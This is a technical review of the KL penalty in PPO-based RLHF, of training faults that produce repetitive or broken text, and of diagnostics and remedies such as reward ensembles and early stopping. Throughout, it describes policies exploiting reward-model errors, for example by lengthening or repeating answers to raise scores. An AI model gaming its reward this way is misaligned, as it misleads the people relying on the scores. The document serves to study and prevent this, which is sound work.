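Most PPO runs on human preferences have set the KL coefficient β between 0.01 and 0.1. No value works for every model, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether a stronger penalty makes completions more varied. Many recent recipes for reasoning and tool use omit the penalty, mostly for reasons that don't apply to training on human preferences.

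### Raising and lowering β

Kirk and colleagues used PPO to train LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts with several values of β, and found that higher values gave less diversity, both among summaries of one post and across posts. The summaries were generally worse too. In theory, a higher β should have made them more varied, because it holds the policy closer to the SFT model.

The scores appear only in plots, and Kirk and colleagues don't explain them. With a large enough penalty, the best policy is the SFT model itself, so diversity must eventually recover as the penalty grows if training works as intended. The stronger penalty may have disrupted training, because the penalty on each token is a noisy estimate and a larger β adds more of that noise to the reward. This would explain why quality and diversity fell together, but nobody has tested it.

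Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got the expected result with Google's Gemma-2B. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made completions of the same prompt more varied and lowered the reward model's score. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1.0 also added variety, but less. β is still not a dependable control for diversity, because this experiment compared two nearby values on one small model and doesn't overturn Kirk and colleagues' result.

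There is better evidence that the penalty keeps training stable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested many variants of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model. In the basic version, the reward score kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The policy wrote longer answers and its perplexity on them fell, which suggests that it had settled into fixed patterns.

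A KL penalty with β at 0.05 kept training stable for much longer. Weaker penalties gave higher reward scores and more drift from the SFT model. Changing PPO's clipping range made little difference and did not stabilise training as the KL penalty did. An entropy bonus could also work, but a 10% change to one of its settings made training fail.

Zheng and colleagues note that Anthropic had used a coefficient of only 0.001 and found no significant effect. The two findings are compatible, because at 0.001 a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by just 0.1 points, which could hardly have changed much.

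### The penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty improves the text or only limits how far training goes. They varied its strength, using a "gold" reward model in place of people and a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. When the policy had moved a given distance from its starting point, the gold score was the same whatever the strength of the penalty.

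If a run with a KL penalty levels off at a divergence of 30 nats, a run without the penalty has about the same gold score when it passes 30 nats. Stopping the second run there would have worked as well as the penalty did.

At a given divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score without making the policy better, and Gao and colleagues turned it off for their other experiments. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update, which slows the drift indirectly, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they don't know why.

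They warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings. The gold score also measures average quality, so two policies with the same score could differ in how repetitive they are. Early stopping is no easier to set than β, because both require finding out how far the policy can diverge before the reward model becomes unreliable.

### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

A fixed β doesn't determine where the policy ends up. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β adjust itself:

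$$e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D}{D^*} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} \times (1 + 0.1\, e)$$

Here $D$ is the current divergence and $D^*$ is the target. If the divergence is 12 nats and the target is 10, the error $e$ is 0.2 and β rises by 2%, for example from 0.05 to 0.051. At 9 nats the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. The targets were 10 nats for positive story continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones.

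The limit of 0.2 on the error means that β never changes by more than 2% per step, even if the divergence is 40 nats, so doubling β takes 35 steps. A controller this slow can overshoot. If the policy stays well above the target for 100 steps, β grows about sevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.36. A divergence of 30 nats then lowers the reward by 10.9 points instead of 1.5, and reducing the divergence affects the reward more than writing well does.

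*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports that when PPO used an adaptive KL coefficient starting at 0.05, its reward began to drop partway through training because the KL term had come to dominate. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but at a much larger divergence.

*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive KL coefficient, β, that started between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats. The paper reports from experience that larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. This is one of the few direct links between KL divergence and repetition, though the paper mentions it only in passing and doesn't measure it.

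According to Lambert, practitioners who still use a penalty have mostly gone back to a small fixed β. TRL, a widely used training library, removed its adaptive controller in a rewrite. The table lists coefficients from preference-training runs and how much each lowers the reward at a divergence of 10 nats.

| Run | β | Cost of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 0.1 | 1.0 |
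| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| InstructGPT, best-rated range | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.0 |

These penalties are only roughly comparable, because reward models use different scales. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards so that the starting model's scores had a variance of 1, but not everyone does. If one reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, it needs twice the β for the same effect. A coefficient copied from another project can easily be several times too large or too small.

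### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training code estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy has sampled. Researchers use three estimators, known as k1, k2 and k3. If $r$ is the sampled token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the policy, they are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

Take again the policy that splits 90/10 between two tokens and the reference policy that splits 60/40, with a true divergence of 0.23 nats.

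| Estimator | When the policy samples the first token (90%) | When it samples the second (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.41 | −1.39 | 0.23 |
| k2 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| k3 | 0.07 | 1.61 | 0.23 |

The k1 and k3 estimators match the true KL divergence on average, but k2 does not. k3 also varies a little less from sample to sample, so it looks like the better choice. PPO code traditionally uses k1, and GRPO uses k3.

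### Why it matters where the estimate goes

The code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as PPO does, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. These choices change the model differently. When the weights change, the average estimate changes both because each completion gets a new estimate and because some completions become more likely to be sampled. Adding the estimate to the loss accounts only for the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the second.

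Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues worked out what this means for k1 and k3 in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). With k1, the first effect averages to zero. In the example, raising the first token's logit slightly raises that token's log-probability by 0.1 times as much and lowers the second token's by 0.9 times as much. The policy samples the first token nine times as often, so the changes cancel on average. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but effectively no penalty, while putting it in the reward gives the correct gradient.

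When k3 is used in the reward, the penalty can push the policy away from the reference. In the example, the policy writes the second token less often than the reference does, but the k3 penalty is 1.61 for that token and only 0.07 for the one the policy overuses, so training makes the rare token even rarer. When k3 is used in the loss, it moves the policy back toward the reference, although it follows the gradient of the forward KL at each token instead of the reverse KL.

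The middle column below shows how strongly the overused token's logit is pulled toward the reference in this example, with negative numbers meaning it is pushed away. The last column shows what happened when Shah and colleagues trained real models.

| Version | Pull towards the reference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.16 (correct) | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | often unstable |
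| k3 in the reward | −0.14 | collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | 0.30 | stable |

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on maths problems with four values of the KL coefficient β from 0.05 to 1. With the k3 estimator of KL in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every value. The two stable versions both did better with a smaller β.

Using k1 in the reward produced more accurate models than using k3 in the loss. At a β of 0.05, the relative improvement was 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. However, k1 in the reward also lowered Qwen's entropy, meaning its output probabilities were more concentrated. Shah and colleagues could not explain the difference in accuracy, and they didn't measure whether the text became repetitive.

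These results support the way PPO has traditionally applied the penalty. They also mean that findings about the KL penalty in GRPO may not hold for PPO, because the two penalties have different gradients. Someone who switches PPO code from k1 to k3 to get a less noisy estimate could make training collapse, and might wrongly attribute the collapse to the reward model.

### Training without a reference policy

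Lambert reports that the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI trained their large models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 without a KL penalty to a reference policy. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty so that the model would improve faster during reinforcement learning. Removing it also saves memory, because training no longer requires running a second copy of the model.

Lambert co-wrote TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. TMax tested a small KL penalty and found that it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe sets β to zero.

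A model trained without a KL penalty doesn't necessarily keep drifting further from its starting model. Lambert shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with GRPO on about a million completions. Its reward climbed steadily, while its divergence from the starting model rose for a time and then fluctuated.

The change happened partly because these models learn mainly from rewards given by a program that checks their output. Such rewards leave the policy fewer errors to exploit, so moving far from the starting model is less risky. For this reason, many developers of reasoning models had already dropped the penalty to let the policy explore more freely.

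Tool use has since made a different kind of drift more urgent. An agent may take 20 or more turns to finish a task, and some attempts take much longer than others. To avoid waiting, the training code often updates the model while older attempts are still running. By the time an attempt ends, the policy being trained may differ from the one that produced the attempt, so the model learns from choices it might no longer make. Mismatches between the sampling and training software widen this gap. In TMax, instability grew once tasks took more than 10 turns and did not appear in tasks with fewer than 5.

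PPO's clipping was designed to limit this kind of drift, but it relies on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which is a poor measure of how much the distribution has changed when the token is rare. If a token goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, the ratio is 2, above the usual limit of 1.2, although the distribution has barely changed. If another goes from 50% to 59%, the ratio is only 1.18, so clipping doesn't limit this much larger shift.

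A 2026 method called divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) instead estimates how much the two distributions differ and drops tokens from the update where the difference is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use related rules that also drop such tokens.

A penalty to the reference policy can still help with this problem. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic puzzle, using samples up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable with β at only 0.005 when they put k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. This fits the TMax finding that a small penalty makes collapses milder. Researchers disagree about whether the extra stability is worth the lost reward, and methods that act directly on the gap between the two policies may provide it while losing less reward.

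### Does this apply to training on human preferences?

The case for dropping the penalty is much weaker when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, whose errors the policy can exploit. Outdated samples are also less of a problem in this setting, because a typical completion is a single answer rather than a long series of turns. Lambert links the penalty's decline to checked rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation.

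The older experiments on preferences mostly favour keeping some penalty. People rated InstructGPT poorly when it was trained without the penalty (β = 0), and Zheng and colleagues needed either a KL penalty or a carefully tuned entropy bonus for long, stable runs. The main evidence on the other side comes from Gao and colleagues, whose unpenalised policies were just as good as penalised ones at the same KL divergence, but got worse if training continued. A developer who removes the penalty from preference training therefore needs ratings from people or a separate judge to decide when to stop.

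## Which training faults break the text even when the reward model is sound?

Faulty code or badly chosen settings can make a PPO model's answers stop early, run on or turn into gibberish, even if the reward model scores every finished answer correctly. These faults are easy to miss because the training program usually keeps running, and the reward it reports may even rise.

### How often runs fail

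Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, tried many combinations of PPO settings on LLaMA-7B. Of 100 runs, 37% diverged, meaning the loss exploded, and only 15% raised the reward. The team needed many months and hundreds of runs to get PPO working acceptably, even though they started from a widely used library and settings that had worked for others.

The researchers were proposing a rival method, also called SuperHF, which samples several completions, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and trains on it with a supervised loss and a KL term. SuperHF raised the reward in 85% of its runs. Although they had an obvious interest in this comparison, the researchers also reported a result in PPO's favour. Good settings for PPO were hard to find, but with the best ones fixed, PPO improved the reward across 20 random seeds about as consistently as SuperHF did.

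Some of the models Mukobi and colleagues trained kept apologising and refusing to answer, invented messages about working on a big tech company's support team, or ended each answer with an irrelevant platitude. The researchers don't say which of these models used PPO. When GPT-4 compared eight models, both PPO models and one of the two SuperHF models did worse. The researchers suspect over-optimisation, so these symptoms may come more from the reward model than from the training code.

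### A value function with a bad starting point

The value function usually starts as a copy of the reward model, whose outputs for unfinished text are meaningless. For one summary, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports outputs of −4.87 on the first token, −1.83 on the last word and 0.65 on the end-of-text token. The early values are far too low as predictions of the final score.

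Because the value model's predictions rise as the text nears its end, almost every token appears to improve the expected score. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.01 per token. With λ at 0.95, a token far from the end gets an advantage of 0.20, the tenth token from the end gets 0.08 and the last one gets 0.01, regardless of what the tokens are. Once the code rescales the advantages to average zero, training reinforces early tokens and suppresses late ones. Stopping early also appears to be an improvement, because almost any real score is higher than the prediction for unfinished text.

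Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this bias makes PPO fail at long reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths and set the KL penalty to zero. A program scored only the final answer, so no learned reward could have favoured short answers. The model's answers still became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell.

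A second problem is that the final reward barely reaches the early part of a long answer. When λ is 0.95, the reward's weight in a token's value-function training target is 0.95 raised to the power of the token's distance from the end. This weight is 0.6% at 100 tokens from the end and practically zero at 1,000.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the value function on samples from a fixed SFT policy until its predictions were accurate. They then set λ to 1 for the value function but kept it below 1 for the policy. The scores measure first-attempt accuracy on AIME problems.

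| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained value function | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained value function and separate λ values | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no value function | 35.8% |

*VAPO* (2025) repeats the diagnosis and adopts both repairs.

Starting the value function from the reward model seems to do less harm when answers are short. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* also starts it this way, and its larger PPO models write good summaries, but these have at most 53 tokens. In Zheng and colleagues' chat experiments, starting the value function from the SFT model or from the reward model gave similar final results, though pretraining the value function made training more stable.

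### Rewards on an unsuitable scale

Reward models trained with the same recipe can have very different scales. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the average score was 0.9 for reward models with 2.8 billion parameters and 4.8 for those with 6.9 billion.

A model can learn to run on if the reward's zero point is badly placed. A completion that never ends gets a fixed score of −1, which is worse than a typical summary's score if that is 0, but better if it is −3. Running on can raise the score on individual posts even when human-written summaries average 0. For example, two SFT summaries printed in the paper score −3.4 and −4.0 with the largest reward model. The PPO summaries of the same posts score 2.9 and 1.3, so by the end of training the policy had nothing to gain by running on for those posts.

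An extreme score can make one sample dominate an update. If 99 completions in a batch score 0 and one scores 10, rescaling the batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives the outlier about +10 and the others about −0.1. The update then strongly reinforces the outlier, including any odd phrase it contains.

In their basic PPO run, Zheng and colleagues saw the policy settle into fixed patterns that earned a long tail of unusually high scores. They call this failure "pattern collapse". The training loss looked healthy, but the KL divergence from the SFT model rose along with the length of the answers.

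Dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation made no difference. Subtracting the mean as well and cutting off extreme values made training more stable, but the same signals kept rising slowly, so the researchers expected a collapse if training continued. Their final recipe added a KL penalty and a pretrained value function, and training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Scaling alone did not cause this failure, because the patterns also exploited errors in the reward model.

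Rescaling rewards can also change the length of answers. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rescaling made summaries shorter, and the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred them less often. At equal length, summaries did about as well with or without rescaling. Mukobi and colleagues found that rescaling improved their PPO runs.

### Steps that are too large

A gradient gives the best direction for a small change in the weights. If the learning rate is too high, one step can move many token probabilities much further than the batch justifies. Clipping doesn't prevent this on the first step for each batch, because every probability ratio is 1 at that point. Further passes over the batch add more steps based on samples that the updated policy might no longer generate.

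The damaged policy then generates the next batch of completions. If nearly all of them are bad, comparing them gives little information about how to produce good text again, and the run may never recover. The policy could end up producing garbled text on every prompt. Little published evidence shows what such text looks like, since Mukobi and colleagues present their diverged runs as loss curves.

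No single learning rate is safe for every project. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* uses 0.000003 with four passes over each batch, and an example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses the same rate with one pass. Zheng and colleagues trained their policy at a sixth of that rate. They also tested how much outdated samples matter by fixing the old policy to the reference model for the whole run. Training only fluctuated in its later stages, though they had expected serious harm.

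Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can disrupt PPO at any learning rate. The same token gets a different probability each time the code computes it, so PPO's ratios of new to old probabilities differ from 1 before any update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* turns dropout off for this reason.

### Answers that run on or stop short

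A model learns to stop only if the end-of-text token counts towards its SFT loss. Training code pads the shorter examples in a batch and leaves the padding out of the loss. Many programs pad with the end-of-text token, so they leave out the real endings too. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* warns that a model trained this way often keeps writing after its summary should have ended. PPO starts from this model, so someone who tests only the final version may blame PPO for a fault that came from SFT.

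Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends padding with the end-of-text token when generating samples for PPO. This is usually harmless during generation, but copying the setting into SFT code can cause the fault.

The code can also read the reward model's score at the wrong token. In the printed summary, reading it two tokens too early would give −1.83 instead of 0.65. PPO would then maximise values that the reward model was never trained to produce, even if its scores for finished text were accurate.

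If the length limit during training is too low, the policy learns to end its answers too early, because completions that reach the limit get a fixed low score. Hugging Face warns that settings that cut off samples too soon are hard to spot in the metrics but obvious when you read the samples.

### Sampling only from the likeliest tokens

Programs that generate text often ignore unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods help a finished model avoid gibberish, but using them during PPO training can encourage it.

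Suppose the reference policy gives each of two common words a probability of 45% and spreads the other 10% over many rare tokens. The policy under training gives the two words 30% each and the rare tokens 40%. The true KL divergence is 0.31 nats, so the KL term should lower the reward. But if the program samples only the top two tokens, every sampled word is less likely under the policy than under the reference, and its estimated KL is log(0.30/0.45), or −0.41 nats. With β at 0.05, fifty such tokens raise the reward by 1.0.

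The policy can therefore earn reward by moving probability to rare tokens that the program never samples. Hugging Face points out that this can be much easier than learning to write better answers. The text gets worse when someone samples from the model without truncation, because 40% of the tokens at such positions are then rare.

A minimum length can have a similar effect. If the program ignores the end-of-text token until an answer reaches 20 tokens, the policy can put most of its probability on that token. Every token the program draws instead then has a low probability under the policy, which makes the estimated KL negative. Without the minimum length, the same model would stop almost at once.

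Truncation can also change a model's entropy when training has no KL penalty. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, studied what happens when every sample gets the same advantage $c$. If $\mu$ is the distribution that the program samples from and $\pi$ is the policy, the logits change on average by

$$\Delta z = \eta\, c\, (\mu - \pi)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With exact sampling, $\mu$ equals $\pi$ and nothing changes. In the example above, the program draws each common word 50% of the time, though the policy gives it 30%. A negative $c$ lowers the logits of both words and raises those of the rare tokens, so entropy tends to rise. A positive $c$ makes the policy more certain of the common words.

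GRPO's advantages average to zero over a group of answers, but not necessarily over the tokens in them. If a correct answer has 500 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a wrong one has 2,000 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the average advantage per token is −0.3. Long answers fail more often, so this imbalance usually raises entropy.

Wang and colleagues tested a 2-billion-parameter model on maths. With truncated sampling, entropy rose when answers that hit the length limit were counted as failures and fell when they were left out of the update. With exact sampling, this choice made no difference. Making four updates per batch instead of one increased the drift sevenfold. Over 100 steps, entropy exploded with truncated sampling but not with exact sampling.

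Computing the training probabilities over only the tokens the sampler could have drawn removed the drift. After ten steps on a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 8.8 percentage points higher with this correction than without it. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same remedy and a simpler one, turning off truncation during training.

### Two programs that disagree about probabilities

Even without truncation, the sampling program and the training program can give the same token different probabilities. Large projects use separate software for sampling and training because each needs different optimisations. The programs load the same weights but round numbers differently and add them in a different order. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why mixture-of-experts models are affected most. These models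 send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones they use.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a maths answer. After "The problem states", the sampling program produced "that", while the training program gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

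To isolate the effect, the researchers built a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match those of the training program. They used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so nothing else differed between the runs. With ordinary sampling software, a mixture-of-experts model's training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280, and its reward on test problems fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With matching probabilities, the training reward reached 0.75 and the test reward reached 0.53.

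GRPO's clipping did not prevent the failure. A smaller model kept a reward of about 0.93 with the matching program, but with ordinary software its reward fell to 0.40 within 650 steps and later to almost zero. Estimates of the KL divergence from the old policy stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, so they gave no early warning of the drop.

These results measure reward rather than the quality of the text. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, links the mismatch to the text more directly. It reports that whole sequences often collapsed because of a severe mismatch on one or a few tokens. The sampling program might give such a token a probability above 40% while the training program gave it 1%. Larger mismatches coincided with exploding entropy, and the developers used strict filtering to keep the affected samples out of training.

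Other teams reweight each token by the ratio between its two probabilities and cap or discard extreme ratios. Yu and colleagues show that a fixed cap mostly affects uncertain tokens. A numerical disagreement that raises the ratio to 1.58 for a token with 10% probability raises it to only 1.006 for a token with 99% probability. They therefore use a tighter cap for confident tokens, which gave the best average maths scores of the corrections they tested.

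### SFT that goes on too long

The fault can also lie in the SFT model. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on maths answers for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then trained both versions with GRPO.

| | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Average test score before RL | 9.1% | 10.0% |
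| Average test score after RL | 17.0% | 14.9% |

The model with longer SFT looked slightly better until RL began. But its entropy was 0.024 nats, about that of a two-way choice split 99.6 to 0.4. A model this certain writes much the same answer each time, which leaves GRPO few differences to learn from. During RL, its gradients were larger but its weights changed less. Too much SFT had a smaller effect on tool-use tasks with a different model, where the final average was 45.1% instead of 47.2%.

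Liu and colleagues repaired the model by averaging its weights with those of the base model and resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence. After RL, the repaired model scored 17.5%. Thirty-two passes is an extreme case, but comparing PPO with SFT can mislead whenever SFT has already made a model's answers nearly identical, because PPO will then seem to reduce variety only slightly.

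### What would remain without these faults?

Faulty training probably explains much of PPO's reputation for instability and broken text. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with correctly implemented PPO beat the SFT model at every summary length. GPT-3.5 preferred the best model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

The same code still produced some broken text. Two runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached divergences of about 50 and 85 nats and produced summaries without spaces, such as one beginning "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. These runs had still succeeded at PPO's objective, since their rewards were higher even after the KL penalty. The reward models are the more likely cause, because those of this size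 agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons.

Most of the sameness among outputs would probably remain even if PPO training had no faults. Mukobi and colleagues found that SuperHF without its KL term also collapsed into very similar completions, while earning the highest rewards. SuperHF has no value function, clipping or probability ratios, so faults in those parts can't explain the collapse. Even with a KL penalty, the objective often favours a narrow range of answers, and a better-implemented PPO run might reach that range sooner.

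It is harder to judge how much of the repetition within single answers would remain. On requests for help, people preferred the answer from Zheng and colleagues' English PPO model 44% of the time and the SFT model's answer 30% of the time. But the researchers generated all the answers with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, so the comparison can't show whether PPO had made the model more repetitive.

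## How can the cause be found, and which remedies have worked?

Repetition in a PPO model may come from a faulty reward, a narrow objective, a bug in the training code, or the SFT model it started from. These causes need different remedies. The simplest way to tell them apart is to compare the SFT model with PPO checkpoints from several points in training.

### Comparing the two models fairly

Both models should answer the same prompts with the same temperature, length limit, and top-k or top-p setting. If the SFT model runs at temperature 1 and the PPO model at 0.7, the PPO model will look less varied even if the weights are identical. A tight length limit cuts off more of the wordier model's answers and makes that model look less coherent. Any repetition penalty should be off, because it can hide repetition.

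Sampling 16 completions for each of 200 prompts is enough to measure diversity and catch rare faults. A loop that affects 1% of completions would appear in about 32 of the 3,200.

People should then compare one answer from each model, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. A model judge is cheaper, but it shouldn't be trained on the same preference data as the reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) scored PPO models with two judges. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences missed some of the decline that a general-purpose language model detected.

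| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL rise, but people increasingly prefer the SFT model | Reward model errors | Edit the suspect feature out of some answers and score both versions |
| Length rises, but people's preference doesn't | Reward model overrates length | Compare answers of similar length |
| Answers to one prompt are nearly identical, entropy is low, and people like each answer | Narrow objective or drift in sampling | Measure the SFT model's diversity; if it is just as low, look at the SFT examples |
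| Answers reach the length limit with a high repeated n-gram rate | Loops | Run the SFT model on the same prompts, then score looping and finished answers |
| Answers reach the limit without repeating | Model never learned to stop, or the limit is too low | Raise the limit and check that the SFT loss included the end-of-text token |
| Entropy jumps, reward collapses and text is garbled | Training fault | Compare token probabilities in the sampling and training programs; restart with a lower learning rate |
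| Estimated KL is negative | Truncated sampling or a minimum length | Remove both and sample again |
| People like the answers, but scores on other language tasks fall | Lost language ability | Run the same tests on the SFT and pretrained models |

### An invented run

The readings below are invented. They describe a chat model trained with β at 0.02 and a limit of 400 tokens. The repeated 4-gram rate is an average over 100-token windows, including the ends of answers, so length doesn't distort it.

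| Reading | SFT model | Update 500 | Update 1,500 | Update 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 8 | 24 | 45 |
| Entropy per token (nats) | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Average length (tokens) | 110 | 135 | 190 | 240 |
| Repeated 4-gram rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Answers that reach the limit | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Embedding distance, 16 answers per prompt | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
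| People prefer it to the SFT model | – | 64% | 61% | 38% |

At update 500, the run looks healthy. By update 1,500, the answers are 40% longer and the reward is much higher, but people like them no more than before, so the extra reward seems to come from length. By update 3,000, the reward has risen again, but people clearly prefer the SFT model.

A training fault is possible but unlikely. The reward minus the KL penalty rises from 0.74 to 1.12 to 1.40, so PPO is improving its objective. Only 2% of answers reach the length limit, so loops that run to the limit can't explain the decline, and the repetition must mostly be in answers that finish normally.

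To test the reward model, we take 200 repetitive answers from PPO update 3,000 and delete the repeated sentences. If the reward model scores the original higher in, say, 70% of pairs, while people prefer the edited version in 85%, then the reward model overrates repetition and PPO has exploited the error. If the reward model scores the edited versions higher, the next things to check are the value function and the training code.

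This run has a separate diversity problem. Embedding distance had fallen by more than half by update 1,500, when people still liked the answers. Going back to update 500 would fix the repetition and recover much of the lost variety. Training further would require a better reward model and probably a change to the objective.

### What the remedies were tested on

Many of the results below don't come from PPO.

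| Remedy | Problem | Method in the tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reward models | Reward errors | PPO, best-of-n | Training and running each one |
| Fresh comparisons | Reward errors | Simulated RLHF | New labels every round |
| Pretraining loss | Lost abilities | PPO | Pretraining data and extra computation |
| Curiosity reward | Diversity loss | PPO | A small extra network |
| Separate entropy weight | Diversity loss | DPO-style training | Another setting to tune |
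| Quality-constrained entropy | Diversity loss | DPO-style training, GRPO-style training | Another setting to tune |
| Forward KL | Diversity loss | GRPO-style training | Saved answers from the starting model |
| Diversity multiplied into the reward | Diversity loss | GRPO | A classifier that compares answers |

Ensembles and separate entropy weights have each been tested by a second team. Fresh comparisons were already in use, and the evidence on them comes from one simulation study. The results for the other methods come from the researchers who proposed them.

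### Remedies for reward errors

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose five models score a plain answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and an odd one 3.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. Both average 1.0, so taking the mean doesn't help. Using the lowest score ranks the plain answer higher, at 0.9 against 0.4. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also works, giving 1.00 for the plain answer and 0.50 for the odd one.

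Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with a large "gold" reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. They also reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With five reward models and either cautious rule, PPO needed a β of only 0.01 to avoid over-optimisation. With a single reward model, it needed a β of 0.2, which made the policy noticeably worse. Without any KL penalty, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it.

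Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and made a reward model from each. This ensemble was better than a single reward model, and usually better than five reward models made from the same pretrained model. But after PPO training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post.

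All five reward models had learned to overrate the same features, so they didn't disagree. An ensemble may cancel out random label errors, like those in Coste and colleagues' test, more easily than a bias that runs through all the data.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by putting several small output layers on one shared network and using the lowest of their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of earlier work, describes another option, which is to average the weights of several reward models into one. Both approaches take less computation to run, but reward models that share most of a network seem likely to share its mistakes.

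Fresh preference data can correct shared mistakes, because people see the strange text that the PPO-trained model writes and can rank it lower. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle of collecting comparisons of outputs from the current best policy, training a new reward model on them and running PPO again, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from SFT models.

In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far the policy could improve.

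Early stopping takes less work. The developer saves checkpoints, has people compare them and keeps the best. This needs no change to the training code, but it doesn't fix the reward model's errors, and it gives up any improvement a better reward model would have allowed.

### Mixing in the pretraining loss

PPO can also make a model worse at tasks that its prompts don't cover. InstructGPT lost ground to GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues responded by adding a term to PPO's objective:

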